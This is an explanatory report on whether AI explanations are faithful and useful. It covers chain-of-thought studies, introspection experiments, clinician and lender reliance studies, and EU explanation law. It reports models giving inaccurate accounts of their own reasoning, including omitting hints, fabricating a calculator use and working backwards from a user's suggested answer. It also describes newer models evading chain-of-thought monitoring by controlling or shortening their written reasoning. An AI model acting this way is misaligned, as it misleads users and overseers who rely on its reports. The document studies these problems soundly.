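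The chain of thought mentioned the hint in 88% of cases, but the answer did so in only 33%. When the chain of thought mentioned it, the answer still left it out 63% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) found a larger gap in some models, including GPT-OSS-120B, which acknowledged hints in 93% of its chains of thought but in none of its answers.

Users often see only the answer. OpenAI hid the chain of thought when it released its first reasoning model, mainly to avoid pressure to train the model to write reasoning that looked good. *An Alien Mind*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), explains that a model has no direct incentive to hide anything in its reasoning if training rewards only the results. Hiding the reasoning from users may keep it more faithful for the developer's monitors, but a doctor or an applicant gets only the less faithful account in the answer.

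The 88% figure is probably too high, because the study looked for keywords from the hint. A model could repeat the professor's opinion, claim to have reached the same conclusion independently and still count as having mentioned the hint. In *Lie to Me*, a language model used as a judge rated 69.7% of cases faithful, while a method that relied partly on matching patterns in the text rated 82.6% faithful. The two methods disagreed most about hints that invited the model to agree with the user, where the gap was 43 percentage points. The models were less faithful about social pressure than about hints that involved breaking rules. This is a concern for medicine, where patients often tell the doctor what they think is wrong.

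The studies used different models, hints and scoring, so they do not show that models became much more faithful between 2025 and 2026. Developers' own reports do not show this either, since *Transparency Disclosures* found that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI both report some results but measure faithfulness differently. Outside researchers can still compare models, and Mayne and colleagues have evaluated 18 leading ones.

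### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Hint experiments show that a model left something out. To show that it described its own method wrongly, researchers need to know what the method was. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case in which they had good evidence. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it correctly answered 95. An attribution graph, the tool that traced the route from Dallas to Austin, showed two processes running in parallel:

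- One estimated the rough size of the sum, which came out near 92.
- The other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

The researchers also tested part of the graph by changing the model's activations. The features for adding 6 and 9 were active in other texts too, including a citation where the model had to predict the year 1995. When the researchers replaced these features with the ones for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

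Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating people's written explanations, but had to learn to add without such guidance. Nothing in that training made its explanations match its method. By contrast, a child who describes carrying the 1 has usually carried it, because the teacher taught the method and the explanation together.

The model's explanation is still a good reason to believe the answer is 95, since anyone can check the steps. It would be much less useful to an engineer trying to find out why the model sometimes gets sums wrong, because it would lead them to look for a mistake in carrying.

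In the addition example, the model was asked for its explanation afterwards, but the same study also found a false account in a chain of thought. The model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it could not calculate the cosine directly. When the user suggested that the answer was 4, the graph showed that the model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, and then wrote 0.8 as if it were the cosine. Suppressing the features for this division made the model less likely to write 0.8. Without a suggested answer, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and the graph showed no sign of any calculation. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the chain of thought matched the graph.

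### Where the likeness to human confabulation fails

The shoppers who praised a pair of stockings and the model that described carrying the 1 both gave the kind of reason people usually give. The survey mentioned above also compares models' explanations with Nisbett and Wilson's results. But the two cases differ in some important ways.

A shopper's theories about why people choose things are at least about people, and they can be accurate, as they were when participants in the study of the job applicant explained their ratings of her intelligence. A language model learns the same theories from human writing, but they may not apply to the way it works. Its explanation of itself could therefore be false even if the same explanation would be true of almost any person.

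The shoppers also seem not to have noticed the effect of position, whereas a model may discuss a hint in its chain of thought and then omit it from the answer. Such a model is more like a loan officer who mentions an applicant's birthplace in private notes but not in the letter to her. Unlike the shoppers, the officer has left a record, so an auditor who can obtain the notes has a good chance of discovering the omission.

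Researchers can also measure what influences a model across thousands of decisions, then use the results to train it to describe itself more accurately. Slovic used a similar but much slower method to measure how much weight his stockbrokers gave each factor.

### Training models to report their own weights

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an experiment that did this. Researchers trained two models to make choices by giving each factor a randomly selected weight, so one factor might count for a lot and another for very little. They then asked the models, in a separate conversation, how heavily they had weighted each factor. Finally, they trained the models on examples of accurate self-reports and tested them on kinds of choices the examples didn't cover. The table gives the correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights that explained their choices.

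| Weights the models had to report | Before training in self-report | After training in self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights the researchers had taught them | .54 and .50 | .74 and .75 |
| Weights they already had | .46 and .40 | .71 and .70 |

Even after training, the reports accounted for only about half of the variation in the weights. The models could not have guessed the random weights from common sense. When models without the special training tried, their guesses correlated with the weights at only .10 and −.01. The models also could not have worked out their weights by rereading their choices, which were in a different conversation.

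The models may nonetheless have recalled facts they learned about themselves during training, without monitoring their decisions as they made them. A lender might not care which they had done if the reports were accurate. But a remembered fact about how much job history usually counts would not show that the model had treated one applicant unusually. Likewise, an expert who recites the rules of the profession does not show whether they departed from those rules in a particular case.

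Another test of self-knowledge is whether a model can describe itself better than an outsider can, and results are mixed. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Binder and colleagues found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than another model that had seen the same evidence. Song and colleagues found no such advantage when models judged whether sentences were grammatical. A model's judgements matched the probabilities it gave the sentences no better than other models' judgements did.

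### Planting a concept in a model's activations

To test whether a model can report one of its internal states, researchers need to know what that state is. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey solved this problem by creating the state himself. For example, he recorded a model's activations while it processed text in capital letters, then subtracted its activations for a control text to get a pattern that represented capitals. He then told the model that he might inject a thought into its activations, added the pattern and asked whether it noticed anything.

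Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, detecting and correctly naming the injected concept about 20% of the time when he used the most effective layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the models he tested in their released form never reported one. When Opus 4.1 succeeded, it reported the injection before writing anything that could have revealed the concept.

Lindsey required a report to meet four conditions before he would call it introspective:

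- It is accurate.
- It depends on the state it describes, so it would change if the state changed.
- The model does not infer it by reading its own output.
- The model represents the fact that it is in that state, and does not merely turn the state into words.

The last condition rules out a model that writes "I am thinking about love" only because the injection made the word "love" more likely. Lindsey did not test this condition directly, but asking whether the model noticed an unusual thought provides some indirect evidence, because the injected concept does not by itself supply the answer "yes".

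*Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) objects that injecting a concept into a model might make it more inclined to answer yes to any question. Trials without an injection cannot rule this out, however rarely the model says yes in them. A better check would be to inject the concept and ask unrelated questions to which the correct answer is no. The objection does not explain how a model names the right concept, though detecting an injection and naming the concept seem to be partly separate abilities. Open models can sometimes tell that something is unusual without identifying it, and then tend to guess a common word such as "apple".

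Another experiment tested whether models use such information without being asked to introspect. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and asked the model about it. The model replied that the word was an accident. When he first injected the pattern for bread into the activations from before the reply, the model instead accepted the word as intentional. It seems to have used its earlier activations to answer, and a faithful explanation after the fact would need that kind of access.

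Training can improve these abilities too. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) reports that a small, seven-billion-parameter model learned to name injected concepts, including some it had not encountered in training. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that the ability to detect injected concepts comes largely from the later training that turns a model into an assistant. But in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), models learned to make decisions well long before they could report faithfully on them, and the ability to report then appeared quite suddenly.

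A 20% success rate under favourable conditions is too low for a hospital or lender to rely on. Even the model's successful reports contained details Lindsey could not verify, such as a claim that the injected thought stood out unnaturally. Naming an injected concept is also much simpler than explaining a diagnosis that depended on dozens of facts.

### Newer models write down less of their reasoning

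While some researchers were training models to describe themselves better, chains of thought were becoming less informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra, released in September, with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one group of tests, OpenAI planted a hint or made some other change, and a second model read the chain of thought and judged whether the change had influenced the answer. The score depends on the share of influenced answers that the second model catches and the share of other answers that it correctly clears, so flagging every answer would not earn a high score.

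Astra scored lower than Sol in most of OpenAI's tests of this and other kinds, mainly because its chains of thought were shorter and more often empty. Much but not all of the difference disappeared when OpenAI compared chains of the same length. In a test that used a patient's opinion as the cue, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave reasons that looked independent of the opinion. Astra's final answers there acknowledged the cue more often than Sol's did, so the chain of thought is not always more faithful than the final answer.

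The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, tested Astra on competition mathematics problems without a chain of thought. It estimated that Astra solves a problem half the time when a person would need roughly 30.9 minutes to solve it. The figure for Sol was 3.6 minutes. The institute warns that Astra's figure may be too high if similar problems were in its training data.

Pachocki concludes that OpenAI's ability to rely on chains of thought is "progressively diminishing". He gives three reasons. Models now mix reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they have become "much smarter even without using verbalized reasoning at all".

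The second of these changes happened quickly. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had found that models struggled to control their chains of thought, even when told that someone was monitoring them. The institute then found that Astra followed instructions about how to write its chain of thought 93% of the time, compared with 48% for Sol. In one of OpenAI's examples, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. Anthropic likewise reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at controlling the content of its written reasoning.

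These results show what the models can do when asked, but not that a model answering a doctor's question would disguise its reasoning. Still, a chain of thought with nothing suspicious in it is weaker evidence than it was when models could hardly control what they wrote.

### Tasks that are too hard to do without writing

Some researchers reply that models will still have to write down their reasoning when a task is hard enough. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) bases this argument on the design of transformers. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence before it has to write something. Suppose a model has 100 layers and can complete one step in each. If a problem needs 1,000 steps, each of which depends on the one before, the model has to write down intermediate results and read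 them back, which lets anyone else read them too.

OpenAI's tests support this argument. Astra's chains of thought generally became easier to monitor as they grew longer, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model could hide necessary reasoning in text about something else. Written reasoning should therefore still show much of what the model did on a long proof or a large programming project.

However, the argument does not establish how hard a task has to be before a model must write out its reasoning. If the institute's estimates are roughly right, the threshold for mathematics problems rose more than eightfold between Sol and Astra. A loan officer may assess an application in less than half an hour, and a radiologist may need only a glance at a scan. Mathematics problems are a poor guide to how much reasoning a model needs for either task, but decisions about individual people often take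 so little time that a model might not have to write anything.

Reasoning that a model has to write down may also be hard to read. Korbak warns that chains of thought could drift from ordinary English, that training could teach models to write what will pass monitoring, and that future designs might let models reason at length without words. The institute found that Astra already reasons in a compressed style and uses more unclear phrases than earlier models did, although people could generally follow its reasoning.

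Even a long, readable chain of thought may omit an influence that required no calculation. Suppose our lender's model writes three pages about an applicant's income, debts and job history, and the case is so close that her foreign birthplace tips it towards refusal. The model had to write down the sums, but it needed no extra steps to give slightly more weight to the facts against her. The three pages could report every sum accurately without mentioning her birthplace.

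## Do explanations help people rely on models when they should?

To study whether explanations help people decide when to rely on a model, researchers have given people advice that is sometimes wrong and recorded when they follow it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that the results conflict, but explanations have often made people follow advice more, whether or not it was right.

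### Why more trust is not better reliance

Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 applications with a model whose advice is right for 80 of them and wrong for 20. She can only approve or refuse, so overruling wrong advice always gives the right decision. Here are invented results for three versions of the model's interface.

| Interface | Follows correct advice | Overrules correct advice | Follows wrong advice | Overrules wrong advice | Right decisions |
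|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 60 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 70 |
| Persuasive explanations | 72 | 8 | 18 | 2 | 74 |
| Explanations she can check | 72 | 8 | 4 | 16 | 88 |

She follows the model most often with persuasive explanations, in 90 cases out of 100. With explanations she can check, she follows it in only 76 but makes far better decisions. The persuasive explanations still improve her results a little, because most of the extra advice she accepts is correct. But if the model were right only half the time and she followed correct and wrong advice at the same rates as before, persuasive explanations would reduce her right decisions from about 62 to 50.

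An experiment with an accurate model can therefore make explanations look helpful when they have only made people more likely to follow the model's advice. Some experiments include no wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but its participants saw only correct advice, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have caught a mistake.

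### Visible formulas and confidence scores

Rudin's case for models that people can follow suggests that users who see a model's formula should be better at catching its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, and most of these people had help from a model. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Everyone saw the same eight facts, and both versions of the model predicted the same prices for all the ordinary apartments.

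People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model as a black box. On ordinary apartments, they would have done better by copying the model's predictions. Participants also saw an odd apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's price was too high because the formula added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see that figure corrected the price less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average, had the same result.

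The researchers suspected that the formula gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the strange layout. In the fourth experiment, they showed some people a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and for those people, seeing the formula was essentially no longer a disadvantage.

A model can also report its confidence, an estimate of how likely it is to be right. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked whether explanations help people more than confidence alone. They noticed that earlier studies had found explanations helpful only where the model was much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with the model, while the model alone was right 87% of the time, so leaving the people out would have helped more than giving them explanations.

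Bansal and colleagues chose tasks at which people and models were about equally good, and recruited 1,626 people. In two of the tasks, people judged whether beer or book reviews were positive. In the third, they answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, better than either alone. People who also saw the words that had most influenced the model reached 88%.

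No explanation helped people significantly more than the confidence score did in any task, even when one of the researchers had written or selected the explanation. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the model's answer lowered people's accuracy when the model was wrong. For book reviews, it raised their accuracy when the model was wrong, perhaps because most of the model's mistakes there were obvious and people had learned to be wary.

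### Clinicians and biased models

Clinicians might judge a model's advice better than online volunteers, who have little expertise to check it against. In an experiment published in JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to decide why patients were struggling to breathe, using X-rays and other information. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they were right about 73% of the time without help. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when a heatmap also showed which parts of the X-ray the model had used.

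The researchers also trained some models to be biased. One predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older, and its heatmap highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. Biased advice lowered users' accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and, according to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), by 9.1 points with them. The heatmaps therefore did little to protect users from the biased advice.

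These heatmaps made the problem visible by highlighting the wrong part of the picture. But to recognise it, a clinician had to realise that the bright patch was bone, that bone reveals age, and that a model might have learned to use age as a shortcut. The Hospitalist reports that each participant saw nine cases, which left little time to learn how a model behaved.

Heatmaps may add little even when the model is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The increase from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

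Experience helps people resist wrong advice, though not reliably. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports on 27 radiologists who rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced ones fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes a similar result from Xu and colleagues for skin diseases, where explanations made lay people more likely to follow wrong advice, while experienced physicians resisted it better. But *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues which found that less experienced clinicians also gain the most from explanations. Hospital trainees may therefore benefit most from explanations while being least able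 to notice a bad one.

Some results are more encouraging. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study that gave clinicians both correct and incorrect recommendations. Explanations improved the clinicians' overall performance, a combined measure of accepting the correct recommendations and rejecting the incorrect ones.

When there are more than two options, a person who rejects a model's bad advice still has to choose correctly among the rest. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians working without AI chose the best treatment for difficult cases only 47.1% of the time. A doctor who sees that a model is wrong about such a patient may still pick the wrong treatment.

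### Fluent explanations from language models

Language models explain their answers without being asked, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) warns that they can state made-up claims as fluently as facts. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult questions with two possible answers, along with a language model's response to each. Half the responses were wrong. Some responses included an explanation, some links to sources, and some both.

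| Added to the answer | Agreed when it was correct | Agreed when it was wrong | Right decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People agreed with many wrong answers because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people agree more with both correct and wrong answers, while sources made them agree more with correct answers and less with wrong ones.

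In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians followed a language model's advice more often when it came with a supporting citation, whether the advice was right or wrong. The model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians whose first answer was wrong switched to the model's correct answer 34% of the time without a citation and 77% of the time with one. But physicians whose first answer was right resisted wrong advice 92% of the time without a citation and only 35% of the time with one. The answers with and without citations may have differed in other ways, so the citations may not account for the whole gap.

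*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation by having high school graduates judge a model's answers to hard science and mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
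| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right, but in their results it increased acceptance only of correct answers. They recommend giving arguments on both sides, which had the best result for wrong answers. But each group had only 25 people, who judged four correct and four wrong answers each, so a seven-point difference could easily be chance. Earlier experiments by Bansal and colleagues also found no significant benefit from explaining the two most likely answers.

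The participants were also poor judges of which explanations showed how the model worked. In 83% of cases, they found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer, even though a different model had written that argument afterwards. They found the model's own reasoning helpful in only 56.5% of cases.

The most favourable result comes from a study of radiologists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4, by then an old model, were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation.

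Part of this benefit came from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 75% to 80%. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where every format was right or every format was wrong, the reasoning made no significant difference, although it still had an advantage in another analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy. They think the reasoning helped radiologists spot mistakes, but radiologists followed about 30% of wrong diagnoses with it and between 25% and 31% without it. Radiologists who saw a list of five possible diagnoses followed wrong advice more often, accepting the first suggestion in at least 63% of the cases where it was wrong.

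*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* also tested explanations. The explanations improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 points with another, and did not measurably reduce how often people overrode wrong advice. But the study found no evidence that explanations made people better at telling good advice from bad.

### Making people think first

Explanations may fail because people don't study them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suggest that people save effort by forming a general impression of a model, and that they treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the model is competent. The researchers tried to interrupt this habit in an experiment that asked 199 people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a picture of a meal and replace it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the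 time.

Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others first had to click a button, wait 30 seconds, or make their own choice, which they could then change. When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw the advice immediately followed it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient 8% of the time. People who faced one of the obstacles followed it 48% of the time and found the right ingredient 27% of the time. People who had no AI were right 49% of the time on the same questions, so the obstacles prevented only about half of the loss in accuracy.

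People with an obstacle scored 57% across all the questions, and people without one scored 56%. The people who were more reluctant to accept wrong suggestions had presumably rejected some good ones too. People who said they trusted the AI more, or liked using it more, tended to do worse when it was wrong. A company that chooses the interface its users say they prefer could therefore choose the one that misleads them most.

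Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw a similar benefit in their third experiment, where people estimated every price before seeing the model's prediction. Those who then saw the model's formula were better at correcting its mistakes than participants in the first two experiments. However, Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped doctors who had not yet formed a view but made little difference to those who had. A hospital may have to choose between protecting its doctors from a model's errors and getting the full benefit of the model's correct advice.

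### Teams that do worse than the model alone

Hospitals and lenders often keep a person in charge of an AI system, hoping that the two together will outperform either one alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experiments and found that, on average, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Combining them helped when people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better.

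That analysis mostly covered older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect experiments on generative AI, which includes language models, from 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people working alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people and AI together did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

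In the newer analysis, people gained more from AI when it came with explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. The finding is also based on comparing people who had AI with people who did not. Our loan officer improved by that measure with persuasive explanations, but she made 74 right decisions and would have made 80 by following the model every time.

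### Do people prefer models or experts?

Doctors and lenders can also go wrong by ignoring a good model, and research on algorithm aversion cited by Hatherley and colleagues suggests that people often do. But Logg found the opposite, known as algorithm appreciation, in a study cited by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. People who knew nothing about the quality of the predictions followed them more closely when they seemed to come from an algorithm than from a person.

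These findings are compatible if people expect algorithms to be accurate and lose confidence in them after seeing one make a mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues put their most unusual apartments last so that an obvious mistake by the model would not affect the other answers. They also cite evidence that people are more willing to accept an algorithm if they can adjust its predictions.

To find out whether seeing a formula makes people more willing to take advice, they used a measure called weight of advice:

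weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

If someone first guesses $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,200,000 and settles on $1,000,000, the weight they gave the model is 0.5. It would be 0 if they kept their first guess and 1 if they adopted the model's price. The weight was about the same for the simple visible formula as for the complicated hidden one. In the first experiment, people had said they were slightly more confident in the simple formula, but they followed it no more closely.

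People's stated opinions of a model also don't always match how they use it. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* cites a 2021 study by Gaube and colleagues in which clinicians expressed scepticism about AI advice but relied on it anyway. However, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that in 10 of 11 studies, clinicians' existing views of AI influenced how readily they accepted its recommendations.

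Explanations from language models seem to persuade people. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people given no sources rated the justification for a correct answer 5.5 out of 7 when the answer came with an explanation and 2.6 when it did not. Wrong answers got almost the same ratings, so an explanation that overcomes someone's aversion to a good model could just as easily overcome their justified suspicion of a bad one.

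### When an explanation makes an answer cheaper to check

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, whom Palod and colleagues cite, argue that explanations rarely help people outperform a model because they rarely help people verify its answers. A simple calculation shows why the cost of verifying matters. It is worth checking advice if

q × d × L > c

where q is the chance that the advice is wrong, d is the chance that the check would reveal this, L is the loss from acting on wrong advice and c is the cost of the check.

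Suppose that 10% of a lending model's recommendations are wrong and each mistake costs the lender $2,000. A loan officer who reviewed each whole application by hand would catch 80% of mistakes, saving an average of $160 per application, but each review would take $200 of her time. She is better off accepting the model's advice. Now suppose the model recommends refusing someone and gives a short job history as the reason. She can compare the start date in the file with a letter from the employer for $10. This check catches only 20% of mistakes, but it saves $40 on average, so she should make it. If the model improves until only 2% of its advice is wrong, the same check saves only $8, so it is sensible for her to skip it even though some mistakes will get through.

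One wrong answer in Kim and colleagues' experiment was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Its explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which makes the share about half. When explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves like this, people still agreed with the answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanations were consistent.

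Participants could also check answers by clicking links to sources, but 189 of the 308 never did. When the answer was wrong, people were right 37.0% of the time if they had opened a source and 24.2% if they had not. Those who clicked may have been more careful anyway. Explanations can also discourage checking by making an answer seem more reliable than it is. When a wrong answer came without sources, people said they would ask a follow-up question about 65% of the time if it had no explanation, but only about 28% of the time if it had one.

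How easily people can check a model's answer depends on what they already know. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who already knew how to solve a problem judged 80% of answers correctly without any explanation, and none of the explanations improved on that. Among people who thought they could solve it with more time, accuracy rose from 47.4% to 64.0% when they saw arguments on both sides. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

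An explanation can make an answer easier to check even if it doesn't describe how the model reached it. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1. It had used a different method, but anyone could follow its explanation to confirm the answer. By contrast, the heatmaps in Jabbour's experiment pointed to what the biased model was using but gave clinicians no quick way to test the diagnosis.

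Many decisions can't be checked the way a sum can, by redoing it. The loan officer can confirm that an applicant started work last year, but she can't tell from that whether the model is right to take off 15 points for combining a new job with high debt. To check that, she would need the repayment records of many earlier borrowers, which an explanation of a single refusal doesn't contain.

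## What explanations does the law require?

Our applicant may be able to compel her lender to explain why it refused her. In the European Union, most of the relevant rules apply only when software plays a part in the decision. In the United States, a lender must give her its reasons for refusing credit whether a model or a loan officer made the decision.

### The disputed right to explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, governs what organisations may do with personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents or a law authorises them. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human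 intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Neither article mentions an explanation. The word appears in recital 71, in the preamble. Recitals guide courts in reading a law but do not themselves create rights. In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would in effect create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that the law required only general information about how a system works, which an organisation could supply before making any decision. Under that interpretation, our lender could simply tell every applicant that it considers debt and job history. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles objected that information is hardly meaningful unless it helps people use their other rights, such as the right to contest a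 decision.

The word "solely" caused another problem, because a credit agency often calculates a score and leaves the decision to a bank. The agency could claim that it had decided nothing, and the bank could claim not to know how the agency had calculated the score. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed this in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under the ruling, the score itself counts as an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign a contract.

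### A phone contract for €10 a month

The CJEU ruled on the right to explanation in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a contract to a customer, whom the court called CK, because of an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025). *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case, notes that her credit score was good, so disclosing it would only have made the refusal more puzzling. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information about the logic involved. When she tried to enforce that decision, a court in Vienna asked the CJEU what exactly the agency had to tell her.

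In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the CJEU held that CK could require a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must also enable her to understand and challenge the decision. The ruling largely settled the dispute over whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation, in favour of those who had argued that it does.

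Disclosing the algorithm would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. The CJEU suggested that an organisation might tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had recommended such counterfactual explanations years earlier. Our lender could tell the applicant what she would have scored with less debt or a longer job history, and what score it requires. If it sent her only the formula, the weight on debt could mislead her about how much her debt had mattered.

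The ruling therefore requires an explanation to be both faithful and intelligible. The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible story about what lenders usually consider. But the CJEU did not say how closely an explanation must match the model or which method an organisation should use to produce it. Anyone with the model can easily check a counterfactual, but a true counterfactual may reveal little about the procedure, since two very different models could give our applicant the same two counterfactuals.

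### Weighing trade secrets

The lender may call its model a trade secret, but under the ruling it cannot refuse to explain the decision on that ground alone. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025), the lender must give the information it wants to protect to a court or a data protection authority, which weighs the lender's interest in secrecy against the applicant's interest in understanding the decision and decides how much she may see. The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal other people's personal data.

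A national law cannot decide in advance whether trade secrets outweigh a person's right of access to their information. An Austrian provision generally denied people this access when disclosure would endanger a business or trade secret. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* explains that the ruling made the provision incompatible with EU law.

This procedure could also catch an unfaithful explanation. If the lender blamed our applicant's income in its letter, she could not tell that its model ignores income, but an authority with the formula could see this at once. For a large neural network, the authority would need staff who could test it. The authority could then show her the counterfactuals and keep the rest secret. The counterfactuals would reveal almost nothing about how a large network works, although they would reveal most of a formula as small as our lender's.

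The GDPR does not give her a similar right when a person decides. She could ask a lender for a copy of the data it holds about her, which might include an officer's notes, but Article 15(1)(h) does not entitle her to the officer's reasoning.

### Explanations for users and affected people under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has separate rules for users and for affected people. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as hiring, policing and assessing creditworthiness. Software can also be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

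Article 13 covers the duties of the company that supplies a system (the provider) to the organisation that uses it (the deployer). Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current wording. A high-risk system must be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. It must come with instructions that cover its accuracy, its limitations and when it may be risky to use. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe technical features that help explain the output.

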